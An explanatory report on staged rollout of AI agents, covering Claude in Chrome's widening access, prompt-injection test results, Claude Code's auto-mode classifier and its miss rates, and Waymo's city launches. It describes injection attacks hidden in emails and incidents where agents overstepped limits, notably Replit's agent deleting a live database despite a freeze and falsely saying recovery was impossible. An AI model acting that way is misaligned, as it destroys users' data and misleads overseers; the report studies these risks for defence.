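A company can avoid much of this guesswork by comparing what the agent said with what happened. If Nubank's agent says it has ordered a card, a separate program can look for the order in the database and compare the address with the one the customer gave. Advani recommends such checks where mistakes have serious consequences. In simulated telecom tasks, where the customer could also check whether a repair had worked, false claims of success made up only 3% of failures. Only one set of tasks was of this type, so it isn't clear that the customer's checking was the reason.

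These checks suit agents better than chatbots, because an agent's actions usually leave records. They could also support a decision to widen an agent's scope. If developers plan to let an email agent delete messages, they can write a program that compares every deletion with the user's request, and run it from the first day. But engineers have to write a new check for each kind of action and give it access to customers' data. Such checks can't assess advice or tone, so they would have missed GPT-4o's flattery.

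The records may also be wrong. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) is about tools that return normal-looking responses containing false values. When a quarter of responses were faulty, unprotected agents gave wrong answers about 25% of the time. A guard that withheld suspicious values reduced this to 3.3%, but the agents then answered only 67% of their tasks. Someone has to handle the rest, so a company that adopts such a guard may see its self-service rate fall even though its agent gives fewer wrong answers.

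### Waiting longer

Some failures can be measured only after a delay. Nubank could ask customers two weeks later whether the card had arrived, and count how many had contacted the bank again. To interpret the results, it would have to keep a control group on the old version for those two weeks. If it tested ten versions of an agent in turn, as it did for card delivery, the waiting alone would take 20 weeks, and the developer might have replaced the underlying model by then. Nubank could test several versions at once, but each group would be smaller.

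A longer trial also exposes people to the fault for longer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. Not all the cases involved the April update, which lasted only a few days, and the report does not establish how far the chatbot caused them. OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress at the time, so a longer trial with the same measures would mostly have collected more thumbs-up ratings.

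After the April update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Measuring this should catch flattery that users tire of, but some may never tire of it. Fortune (2026) reported that some users protested when OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, partly because they found its successor cold. Sharma and colleagues found a more serious limit to measuring satisfaction in conversations where people had acted on false beliefs that Claude had encouraged, for example by moving house or ending a relationship. Most of these people still held the belief and expressed no regret, so they might well have reported being satisfied in a later survey.

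## Claude for Chrome: widening access to a browser agent

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's Claude read web pages, click, type and fill in forms on sites where the user is logged in. Anthropic released it to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025 and to all paying customers within four months. The bugs that degraded Claude's answers that summer did not depend on what people outside the company did, but a browser agent can also fail because someone attacks it, and attackers have more reason to try once it has many users.

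### From 1,000 users to every paid plan

Anthropic first released the extension, now called Claude in Chrome, to subscribers on Max, one of its more expensive plans. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) list which groups got access that year and when.

| Date | Who had access | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | First release |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks, which continue while the user looks at another tab |
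| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waiting list | Work across several tabs, and a new default model |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks, and approval of a whole plan at once |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans | Control from other Anthropic programs, and site restrictions that a company can set |
| August 2026 | All paid plans, as a finished product | Automatic approval of actions that pass a safety check |

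The extension's connection to Claude Code had left preview slightly earlier, around 1 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Week 27 · June 29* (2026).

Most of these steps did more than give more users access. In the pilot, Claude asked before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying or sharing personal data, although users could choose an experimental autonomous mode with fewer interruptions. From November, they could approve a plan once and let Claude carry it out. By late 2026, the extension's side panel started by default in "Automatically approve" mode, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*. In this mode, an automatic check reviews each action as Claude works, and Claude pauses only when something needs the user's approval. Companies on the Enterprise plan have to turn the extension on themselves.

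### Instructions hidden in a web page

A language model receives the user's request and the content of a web page in the same stream of text, and has to distinguish instructions it should follow from material it should only read. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker tries to make the agent follow instructions hidden in content it reads.

Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to draft replies to meeting requests. One email, apparently from a supplier, contains instructions in white text that the user can't see, directing Claude to forward all emails containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. If Claude follows this prompt injection, the user still gets the drafts and may never notice the theft. Browser agents are especially exposed because any page, advertisement or document may contain such instructions, and an agent that can click and type can do harm in many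 ways.

A pilot with 1,000 users is a poor target for attackers who plant instructions on web pages. They gain nothing unless an agent reads the instructions, and in September 2025 hardly any visitors to a typical page were using Claude. The attack takes as much work to develop for a thousand possible victims as for a million, so it makes sense for attackers to wait until more people use the agent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) similarly notes that a browser agent becomes a more valuable target as it helps people do more.

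Anthropic's choice of testers probably reduced the number of attacks further. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, it asked for trusted users without sensitive or safety-critical setups, and advised them to start with sites they trusted and to avoid financial, legal and medical ones. These precautions protected the testers but made the pilot less representative of later use.

### The same agent at two levels of attack

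Suppose that 1% of the attacks that reach a browser agent succeed. In one month of a pilot, 1,000 users might meet 20 attacks between them. The expected number of successful attacks is

20 × 0.01 = 0.2,

and the chance that none succeeds is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. A year later, the agent has a million users, who meet 100,000 attacks a month. The expected number is now

100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 a month.

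The company has 1,000 times as many users but 5,000 times as many successful attacks, because each user now faces five times as many attacks. The agent has not changed. Even if the company had cut the attacks' success rate to 0.1%, there would still be 100 successful attacks a month.

The confidence horizon does not account for this, since Bishop and colleagues assume a constant chance of failure per task. The company also doesn't know how many attacks its pilot users faced. It can count only the attacks flagged by its *classifiers* (programs that sort content into categories, here suspicious and harmless). Even if it knew that there had been 20 attacks and that all had failed, the rule of three would exclude only success rates above about 15%.

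A pilot provides much better evidence about ordinary use. A thousand people can show within weeks whether Claude clicks the wrong button on common sites or a classifier keeps interrupting harmless tasks. Anthropic hoped to learn what people ask for, which sites they visit and how malicious content appears in practice, none of which it could fully reproduce in its own tests.

### What the attack tests measured

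Anthropic had to run its own attacks on Claude to get evidence about injections. Before the pilot, it ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, and 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. New safeguards, including better standing instructions and blocks on some kinds of website, had reduced this to 11.2% by the time the pilot opened.

In one successful attack that Anthropic described, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without asking the user. The new safeguards stopped the same attack. Anthropic ran all the tests in autonomous mode, so the results mostly leave out the protection that a watchful user would add.

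A separate set covered four types of attack specific to browsers, such as form fields that people can't see. On this set, the safeguards cut the attacks' success rate from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic did not state the size of the set. The smallest set that could give 35.7% is 14 attacks, with five successes. If the set was that small, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

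The test Anthropic published in November used a more persistent attacker, a program that tried and combined many techniques known to work. The program had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic counted only attacks Claude encountered, so a hidden instruction on a page Claude never opened did not count as a failed attack.

| Results published | Attacks used | Model | Before safeguards | With safeguards |
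|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 test cases | Not stated | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Program that combines known techniques | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| August 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the November 2025 safeguards |
| August 2026 | Same | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0%, with the August 2026 safeguards |

The November results show that much of the progress came from the safeguards. The improved safeguards cut the attack success rate from 13.8% to 2.0% even for Sonnet 4, an older model. The safeguards from the start of the pilot had cut it only to 10.7% for Sonnet 4, and from 8.0% to 7.6% for Opus 4.5. Those same early safeguards had halved the success rate in the August test, so they were much less effective against the new attacker.

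These rates are per attack, and an attacker may be able to try repeatedly. If 100 emails to the same person each had an independent 1.4% chance of success, there would be a 76% chance that at least one succeeded. The attempts are probably not independent, because a model that resists one email is likely to resist a similar one. The share of test environments in which at least one attempt succeeded would better measure the risk from repeated attempts, but Anthropic did not publish it.

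By August 2026, no attack in the older test succeeded against Anthropic's newest models, even without the extra safeguards, so the company retired it. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports results on a replacement, for which professional testers supplied stronger attacks. Attacks on Opus 4.5 with the safeguards of November 2025 succeeded 1.4% of the time in the earlier test and 16.7% of the time in the new one. The stronger attacks are the most likely reason for the increase. The tests also differed in how long the model could think and in how Anthropic graded the results, but the new grading produces fewer false positives, which would lower the rate.

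Real attackers may be less skilled than professional testers. But the 1.4% applied only to one collection of attacks, and Anthropic could not know in November how Claude would do against better ones.

The same caution applies to the latest results. With current safeguards, none of the test attacks succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in cases that Anthropic judged low in severity. This is a large improvement, because these attacks had worked well against Opus 4.5. But Anthropic trains its models on a growing library of attacks, some from outside testers, and did not state whether it had kept the test attacks out of that training. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns users that the risk "is not zero" and that new attacks may differ from those it tested.

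On the day the pilot launched, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) repeated a prediction in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* that browser extensions of this kind were "fatally flawed" and that nobody could build one safely. The later results make this look too pessimistic about known attacks, but they can't show whether somebody will find a new attack that works.

### What Anthropic offered as evidence at each step

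When Anthropic opened the extension to the first 1,000 users, it published the August attack tests and mentioned that its staff had used early versions for calendars, expense reports and similar work. The release notes for the expansions on 16 and 29 September list new features but no test results. When Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November, it published that month's attack tests and wrote that the improvements they measured had informed its decision. The release notes also mention "months of testing". Less than four weeks later, in December, the extension reached all paid plans, and the release notes gave no newer attack results. In August 2026, Anthropic again cited its improved defences and attack tests.

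The published case for widening access therefore rests mainly on attack tests. The pilot contributed indirectly, since Anthropic adds attacks it sees in real use to its training library. These announcements don't include how many tasks the pilot users ran, how many attacks they faced or whether any succeeded. Without those numbers, outsiders can't use the pilot as evidence of safety, though Anthropic may have learned much from it.

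Relying on attack tests was reasonable for this failure. Anthropic had tested Claude in autonomous mode, so the results were also more relevant to later, less supervised use than a record of tasks users had approved one by one would have been.

Attack tests can still miss other routes to the same harm. In March 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Oren Yomtov of Koi Security had found a flaw in the extension. The extension accepted prompts from any web address ending in claude.ai. Combined with a second flaw, this let any website send Claude instructions as if the user had typed them. The user only had to visit the page. Anthropic's published tests measured whether Claude obeyed instructions in the content it read, so a model with a perfect score could still have obeyed instructions that appeared to come from the user. By then, users on all paid plans had had access to the extension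 for about three months.

### Actions that Claude still can't take alone

Anthropic loosened some restrictions as it widened access. In the pilot, it blocked Claude from financial, adult and pirated-content sites. By late 2026, Claude could open financial sites with the user's permission, but Anthropic still blocked adult and pirated-content sites.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode, including permanently deleting emails or files, entering sensitive information and changing permission settings. The deletion rule covers the harm in the "mailbox hygiene" attack if Claude or the software around it recognises the action as a permanent deletion. The guide prohibits some other actions altogether, including creating accounts, trading investments and carrying out instructions found in emails or web pages. It also lists purchases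 as prohibited, but according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, Claude asks before making them.

Users can also choose "Skip all approvals", a mode in which no automatic check reviews Claude's actions. The August 2026 results with full safeguards don't apply to this mode, because those safeguards included the check.

How much these restrictions help depends on what enforces them. A site block enforced by separate software still works when a prompt injection has misled the model, but a rule that the model has only been trained to follow may fail along with the model's other defences.

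### OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI also started with a small group, then widened access and scope together. It released Operator, an agent with its own browser, to US subscribers on its Pro plan on 23 January 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) promised wider access once the company was confident in its "safety and usability at scale". OpenAI (2025) reported that, in its tests, the first Operator model was susceptible to 23% of prompt injections and its May replacement to 20%, but the main defence was a separate monitor that could pause the agent. On 17 July, OpenAI began giving Pro, Plus and Team subscribers a successor, ChatGPT agent, which could also run commands and read from connected services such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) acknowledged that more tools and more users raised the overall risk, despite new safeguards. Enterprise and education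 customers got access on 8 August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025).

The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports mixed results from attack tests. The model alone ignored 95% of irrelevant instructions in its visual browser, compared with 89% for the latest Operator. But it resisted only 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch private data and send it out, compared with 75% for Operator. OpenAI added monitors, turned off the agent's memory of earlier conversations, and kept a "Watch Mode" that pauses the agent on sensitive sites such as email if the user stops watching. The agent was also supposed to ask before taking actions with outside effects. In tests it did so at least 91% of the time, and every time for financial transactions.

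OpenAI later built an agent into its own browser, Atlas. Stan's *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reports that the company then announced it would close Atlas on 9 August 2026. The agent features moved to ChatGPT's desktop app and a Chrome extension, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026). Prompt injection remained a problem for OpenAI's newer models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed directly into a chat rarely succeeded against GPT-5.6, but attacks through tools and outside content, the kind a browser agent faces, succeeded more often.

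## Coding agents: moving from read-only to write access

A browser agent mostly acts on one person's accounts, but a coding agent may work on programs and databases that a whole company shares. It can do little harm there until someone lets it change them. *Safe Rollout*, from the code-hosting service GitHub, recommends granting this *write access* in steps. An automated workflow should start in *report-only* mode, in which it reads the project and reports what it finds. In *staged* mode, it also shows the exact changes it would make, without making them. In *shadow evaluation*, it makes changes to a stand-in, such as a temporary copy of the project. It should write directly to *production*, the live system that people use, only after these steps.

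| Step | What it can show | What can first go wrong at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | Whether the agent finds real problems | It describes a problem correctly but proposes the wrong change |
| Staged writes | Whether the proposed changes are sensible | Sensible changes fail, repeat or clash when the agent makes them |
| Shadow evaluation | Whether the changes work on a copy | The changes affect people, data or connected systems that the copy lacked |

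Suppose an agent closes duplicate bug reports. Two people report the same bug within seconds of each other, and each report starts a run of the agent. One run proposes to close the first report as a duplicate of the second, and the other proposes the reverse. A reviewer who saw only one preview would approve it, but together the two closures would leave the bug with no open report. Shadow evaluation can reveal this if the engineers start both runs at once. It would not reveal that closing a report emails the 300 people who follow it, because nobody follows the reports in a temporary copy.

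GitHub says staged mode is usually enough when the main risk is poor judgement. It recommends shadow evaluation when the agent's write operations need testing, such as when several runs may overlap or the agent needs permissions in more than one project. It doesn't specify how many good previews justify the next step. By the rule of three, 300 previews without a bad change would rule out only error rates above about 1%, and they would provide no evidence about overlapping runs.

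GitHub also advises saving each proposal when the agent makes it and recording who made any later correction. A change by another program doesn't show that the agent chose the wrong label, and an uncorrected label may not have been checked.

A realistic copy is hard to build. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) explain that fully testing an agent requires a nearly live environment and some way to check every file, database entry and outside service the agent changed. They cite a finding that only 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects cover security, performance, privacy and similar requirements. An agent may also pass a test and then fail it when nothing has changed. If it mishandles a task one time in ten, it has a 90% chance of passing a single test but only a 35% chance of passing ten in a row, so engineers need to repeat each shadow test.

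### Users who reduce supervision themselves

Under GitHub's steps, somebody has to decide when an agent is ready for the next one. With Claude Code, the user often makes that decision by turning on automatic approval. By default, the agent needs the user's approval before it runs a command or edits a file. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

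Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users were still supervising, but by watching and stepping in instead of approving each action. This works well when a task goes wrong gradually, but a command that deletes a database may finish before the user has read it. Many interruptions had little to do with danger. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

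The rise in automatic approval doesn't show that individual users came to trust Claude more. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so a user with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start, and people who had a bad experience may have left. Anthropic adds that some users were probably just changing a default they didn't like.

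Users also gave Claude longer tasks. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady across model releases, so Anthropic believes that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These figures are encouraging evidence about ordinary performance, but a rare disaster would hardly affect either of them.

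Anthropic also examined requests that other companies' programs had sent to its models. It found some human involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none. The study covers only Anthropic's models, and Anthropic often could not distinguish real actions from tests.

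Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules, such as one that allows any Python program, allow almost anything in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. A company may believe that its developers approve each action when many no longer do.

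### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic responded with *auto mode*, in which a classifier handles most approvals. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced it on 24 March as a preview for the Team plan, with Enterprise and API customers to follow within days. Anthropic then still recommended using it in isolated environments. The company opened auto mode to all users on 10 July and made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August.

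Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks Claude's actions. Claude can read and search files without approval, and can also edit files inside the project because users can review and undo those edits. The classifier checks almost everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services. It sees the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A quick check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower one then reconsiders what the quick one blocked. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude has to ask the user.

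| Actions tested | Number | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes most false alarms, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% comes from about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The test also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because all 52 were actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards.

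In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode failed to stop most actions that exceeded the user's permission.

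Whether auto mode makes an agent safer depends on what it replaces. For someone who had turned off all checks, a classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions prevents most of the harm. Claude would have to attempt about six times as many actions for the same number of dangerous ones to get through.

Whether auto mode is safer than approving each action by hand depends on how carefully the person reads the requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and, once in each session, replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked the same commands 89% of the time. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with a real database. The obvious danger of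 the commands also probably favored auto mode, because its classifier has the most trouble with ambiguous consent. Still, the gap is so large that auto mode very likely does better than a tired person clicking "approve".

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so they may have used the two modes for different work.

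The testers' results also affect how much a supervised stage can show about the harm an agent would do without reviewers. If reviewers catch only 14% of dangerous commands, an agent that behaves the same way without them would do about 16% more harm (1/0.86 ≈ 1.16). If they catch 90%, it would do ten times as much harm as it did with them. A company that wants to stop requiring approval should first measure how often its reviewers refuse bad requests, as Anthropic did, by planting a few that have no effect even if approved.

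### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, a coding agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, the software-business community he founded. Lemkin was using Replit, an online service where people create apps by describing them to an agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held information on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

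By SaaStr's own account, this happened after nine days of work, during a freeze in which Lemkin had told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. The agent received empty results from the database, "panicked" and ran commands that destroyed the data. It then told him recovery was impossible. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin reported that the rollback did work.

Lemkin had not realised that the test and live versions of the app shared a database. He believed he was still trying things out, but the agent had had direct write access to production all along.

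A percentage rollout would not have saved his data. If Replit had first given the agent to 1% of its customers, fewer people would have faced this risk, but any of them could still have lost an entire database.

The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and SaaStr reports that Replit had no way to enforce it. If the software had required approval for deletions, Lemkin could have refused, but he might also have approved, thinking the agent was clearing out test data. A database login without permission to delete would have been safer than an approval request he could misunderstand.

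A separate test environment would have been the most reliable protection, because the agent would then have deleted only test data. In a post quoted by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company had begun separating test and live databases automatically. According to Replit's current documentation, the editor keeps using the test database after a customer publishes an app. This protection fails if the agent can reach the live system from the test environment, as the one at PocketOS could.

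### The AWS outage and Amazon's Kiro

Amazon disputes the press account of a similar incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. According to Reuters' summary of the report, Kiro caused a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 when it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people and that AWS never published its internal report.

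In a public reply, Amazon blamed user error, "not AI". It said someone had misconfigured a *role*, a set of access permissions, which could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. It also called the interruption very limited, saying that it affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The Decoder quotes a senior AWS employee who described this and another outage involving an AI tool as "small but entirely foreseeable".

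The two accounts are partly compatible, since a misconfigured role could explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment, while the newspaper's sources describe Kiro's decision to do so. The disagreement is over whether an engineer with the same role would have been as likely to make this mistake. The Financial Times report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, includes Amazon's statement that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To check this, outsiders would need to know how many changes agents and people each made with such permissions, and how many of each went wrong.

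According to Briefly's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the employee involved had broader permissions. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* adds that two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, but Kiro had its operator's permissions. A second person who saw that Kiro was about to delete a live environment would probably have stopped it. Amazon's explanation makes a second person's approval look more important, because it means one wrong setting was enough to bypass the check.

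Giving Kiro to 1% of engineers would have made such an incident less likely on any given day, but a single engineer with access could still have caused one. The separation between AWS regions did more to limit the harm, since customers elsewhere kept the service. A trial on a realistic copy of the environment could have shown in advance how long it takes to recreate, but it would not have stopped Kiro from deleting the original as long as Kiro had permission.

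### Harm beyond the 1% group

Google's assumption that a fault stays within the canary group is often wrong for coding agents, because people in that group share systems with everyone else.

Suppose a company with 10,000 engineers gives an agent to 100 of them. Each engineer uses it for 50 tasks a day, which makes 50,000 tasks in ten days. On one task in 100,000, the agent mistakes the company's main customer database for a test copy and deletes it. The chance that this happens during the trial is

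1 − exp(−50,000/100,000) ≈ 0.39.

If it does happen, every customer loses data, even though only 1% of the engineers had the agent.

Limiting the trial to a small group still makes losing the database less likely. If all 10,000 engineers used the agent, it would run 500,000 tasks a day, and the chance of losing the database on the first day would be over 99%. The trial also gives the company time to notice smaller mistakes, but losing the database would do as much damage during the trial as after a full release.

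Anthropic describes two such mistakes. A user told Claude to "cancel my job", and Claude tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. In another session at the company, Claude tried to stop programs across about 2,000 pods (small groups of programs that run together on a server) and queued deletions that would have ended other people's training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode blocked both steps.

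To limit how much harm an agent can do, a company has to limit what the agent can reach. It can give each agent its own login that works only with its user's data, or keep the most important databases out of reach. Engineers can test these limits directly by trying to delete an unimportant record outside them.

### What a rollback can restore

Returning to an earlier version of an agent stops further deletions, but the company needs a backup to get the lost records back.

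Lemkin recovered his data using Replit's rollback, which returns the whole app, including the database, to an earlier checkpoint, according to documentation quoted by The Stack. A rollback also discards every change made since that checkpoint. If a shop's customers have placed 200 orders since then, rolling back restores the deleted records but removes those orders. This matters little for an app still in development, but much more for a busy live service.

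Lemkin also nearly gave up on the recovery because he believed the agent. People should therefore know how to restore their data without asking the agent that deleted it, and should have practised doing so.

Restoring a checkpoint can't undo actions that have already taken effect outside the system, such as sending an email. Lonkar recommends identifying irreversible actions before letting an agent take them, and applying stricter controls to those. For other actions, engineers can prepare a compensating step in advance, such as a refund.

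### Rules for agents that update themselves

Some agents can change their own instructions, memory or tool settings, and could widen their own scope this way. Lonkar's evidence-governed scheme, from November 2026, is meant for deciding which of these updates an operator should keep. An update passes through four states. It starts as a *candidate*, frozen so that no one, including the agent, can change it during testing. It becomes *audit-passed* if it does well enough on new tasks and meets every mandatory requirement, such as limits on permissions. It then enters a *canary* phase with restricted use, and finally becomes *committed* as the agent's normal configuration.

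To pass the audit, an update must improve at least one chosen measure by a useful amount without making any protected ability much worse. Lonkar compares protected abilities with a fixed earlier version instead of the latest one. This prevents the gradual decline that Google's canary comparisons can miss.

The audit also corrects for a grader that is too generous. In Lonkar's main example, a harmful update lowers the agent's true score by 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the automatic grader overrates the change by 0.25. The update therefore appears to improve the score by 0.15, well above the required 0.05. Lonkar has a more trusted method grade a separate sample of tasks, which reveals the error of 0.25. Subtracting it gives −0.10, and the update fails. The full calculation also subtracts a margin for chance:

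*L* = *d* − √(2 ln(1/*e*) / *n*) − *w* − √(8 ln(1/*c*) / *m*).

Here *d* is the average improvement according to the automatic grader on *n* tasks, and *w* is the average amount by which the grader overrates the change on *m* other tasks. The small probabilities *e* and *c* limit the risk of error in each part. They shrink with every new update, so that an agent can't get a bad update accepted just by proposing enough of them. The update passes on a measure only if *L* reaches the required level.

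An operator needs nearly 85,000 graded tasks for each measure to be about 99% sure of accepting a first update that beats the requirement by 0.10. The trusted method has to grade about 68,000 of them, which would take a person about 3,400 hours at three minutes per task. The hundredth update needs about 232,000 tasks.

Lonkar suggests using the canary phase to limit the agent's tools, data access, number of tool calls, running time and spending, as well as its traffic. Splitting traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises. For one that can modify records, Lonkar considers shadow mode or human approval more suitable than a live canary, which is consistent with GitHub's advice.

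Before the canary begins, the operator has to decide what conditions will stop it and who has the authority to stop it. The agent may not change itself during this phase, because it would then no longer be the version that passed the audit. Anyone who checks the results repeatedly needs either a sequential test, like the one at Netflix, or a fixed limit. Lonkar leaves the limits to each operator, though zero is the obvious limit for unauthorized deletions.

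Lonkar tested only the statistics, in a simulation without a real agent. The simulation covered 3,000 series of ten updates under each set of conditions. When the grader was overgenerous, the uncorrected audit accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the 3,000 series. The corrected audit accepted no harmful updates, but it also rejected between a quarter and a half of the good ones when the samples were small (5,000 tasks each).

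In another run, Lonkar deliberately made the trusted sample unrepresentative, so it showed an error of 0.05 instead of 0.25. The corrected audit then accepted harmful updates in all 3,000 series. An operator could easily use an unrepresentative sample by accident when giving an agent a new permission, for example by checking the grader on drafting tasks before letting the agent delete mail.

An audit of average scores is also a poor way to find rare disasters. If an update makes an agent delete the wrong database once in 10,000 tasks, its average score falls by at most 0.0001, far too little for any of these tests to detect. Lonkar acknowledges this and recommends separate, strict requirements for such events. Lonkar also says a trained classifier should not be the only thing enforcing a rule when a violation would be unacceptable. By that standard, auto mode should not be the only barrier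 between an agent and a live database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

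## Waymo's route from employee-only rides to public service

A coding agent used by only 1% of a company's engineers can still damage a database that everyone uses. Similarly, a robotaxi that carries only a few employees still shares the road with everyone else in the city. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, faces this problem whenever it starts service somewhere new. By September 2026 it was offering driverless rides to the public in 14 cities, and it takes similar steps in each.

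### Denver and San Francisco

Waymo introduced its cars in Denver in September 2025 and spent about ten months preparing them with a human specialist in the driver's seat. On 8 July 2026, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that rider-only operation would soon begin in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, at first for employees. The Colorado Sun reported that the service covered only some Denver neighbourhoods in this phase, and that Waymo would not say how many employees it had there.

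The first members of the public rode on 1 September, less than eight weeks after the announcement. Prentzel's *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (2026) reports that the service then covered 60 square miles, most of the city, with "dozens" of cars and no trips to the airport. Tens of thousands of people had signed up, and Waymo promised in *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* to admit more of them steadily. Dozens of cars can't serve that many people, so Waymo would have had to admit them gradually even if it had no remaining doubts about safety.

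These phases took much longer in San Francisco. The first rider-only trip there, in March 2022, carried a Waymo engineer, according to Waymo's *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay*. For six months before that, selected residents called Trusted Testers rode with a specialist at the wheel. Waymo did not get permission to charge the public for rider-only trips in California until August 2023, 17 months after the engineer's ride. In the suburbs of Phoenix, the first public rides without a driver came three years after the first public testers in 2017.

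The comparison is rough, because a California regulator had to approve paid service, while free public rides could start earlier. Still, Waymo clearly moves through the stages faster than it used to. *Safe, Routine, Ready*, from November 2025, calls the step to rider-only operation "routine". In each new city, Waymo compares its cars' driving with a proven baseline and looks for local peculiarities. It reports finding these less often with every city. This resembles a canary comparison, with past performance as the control. The announcement gives no figures from these comparisons.

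By March 2026, Waymo estimated that its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver. Those miles are good evidence about situations most cities share, such as another driver running a red light, but weaker evidence about Denver's conditions. Waymo chose Denver partly for its cold weather, and uses a new vehicle there, the Ojai, which it designed with snow in mind. The employee phase fell entirely in summer. Waymo had presumably done some winter driving with specialists, but it opened the service to the public before its cars had spent a winter in Denver without specialists. Bishop and colleagues warn against generalizing from summer to winter in this way. Waymo can avoid the problem by stopping the cars in heavy snow, as its approved operational design domain in California requires when snow or ice is widespread on the road.

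### What changes at each phase

Supervision falls when the specialist leaves the car. Opening rides to the public doesn't change the driving system, but the new passengers are less familiar with it than employees and may request different destinations and times. In Denver, Waymo expanded the service area at about the same time as it admitted the public, so either change could have caused any new problem in September.

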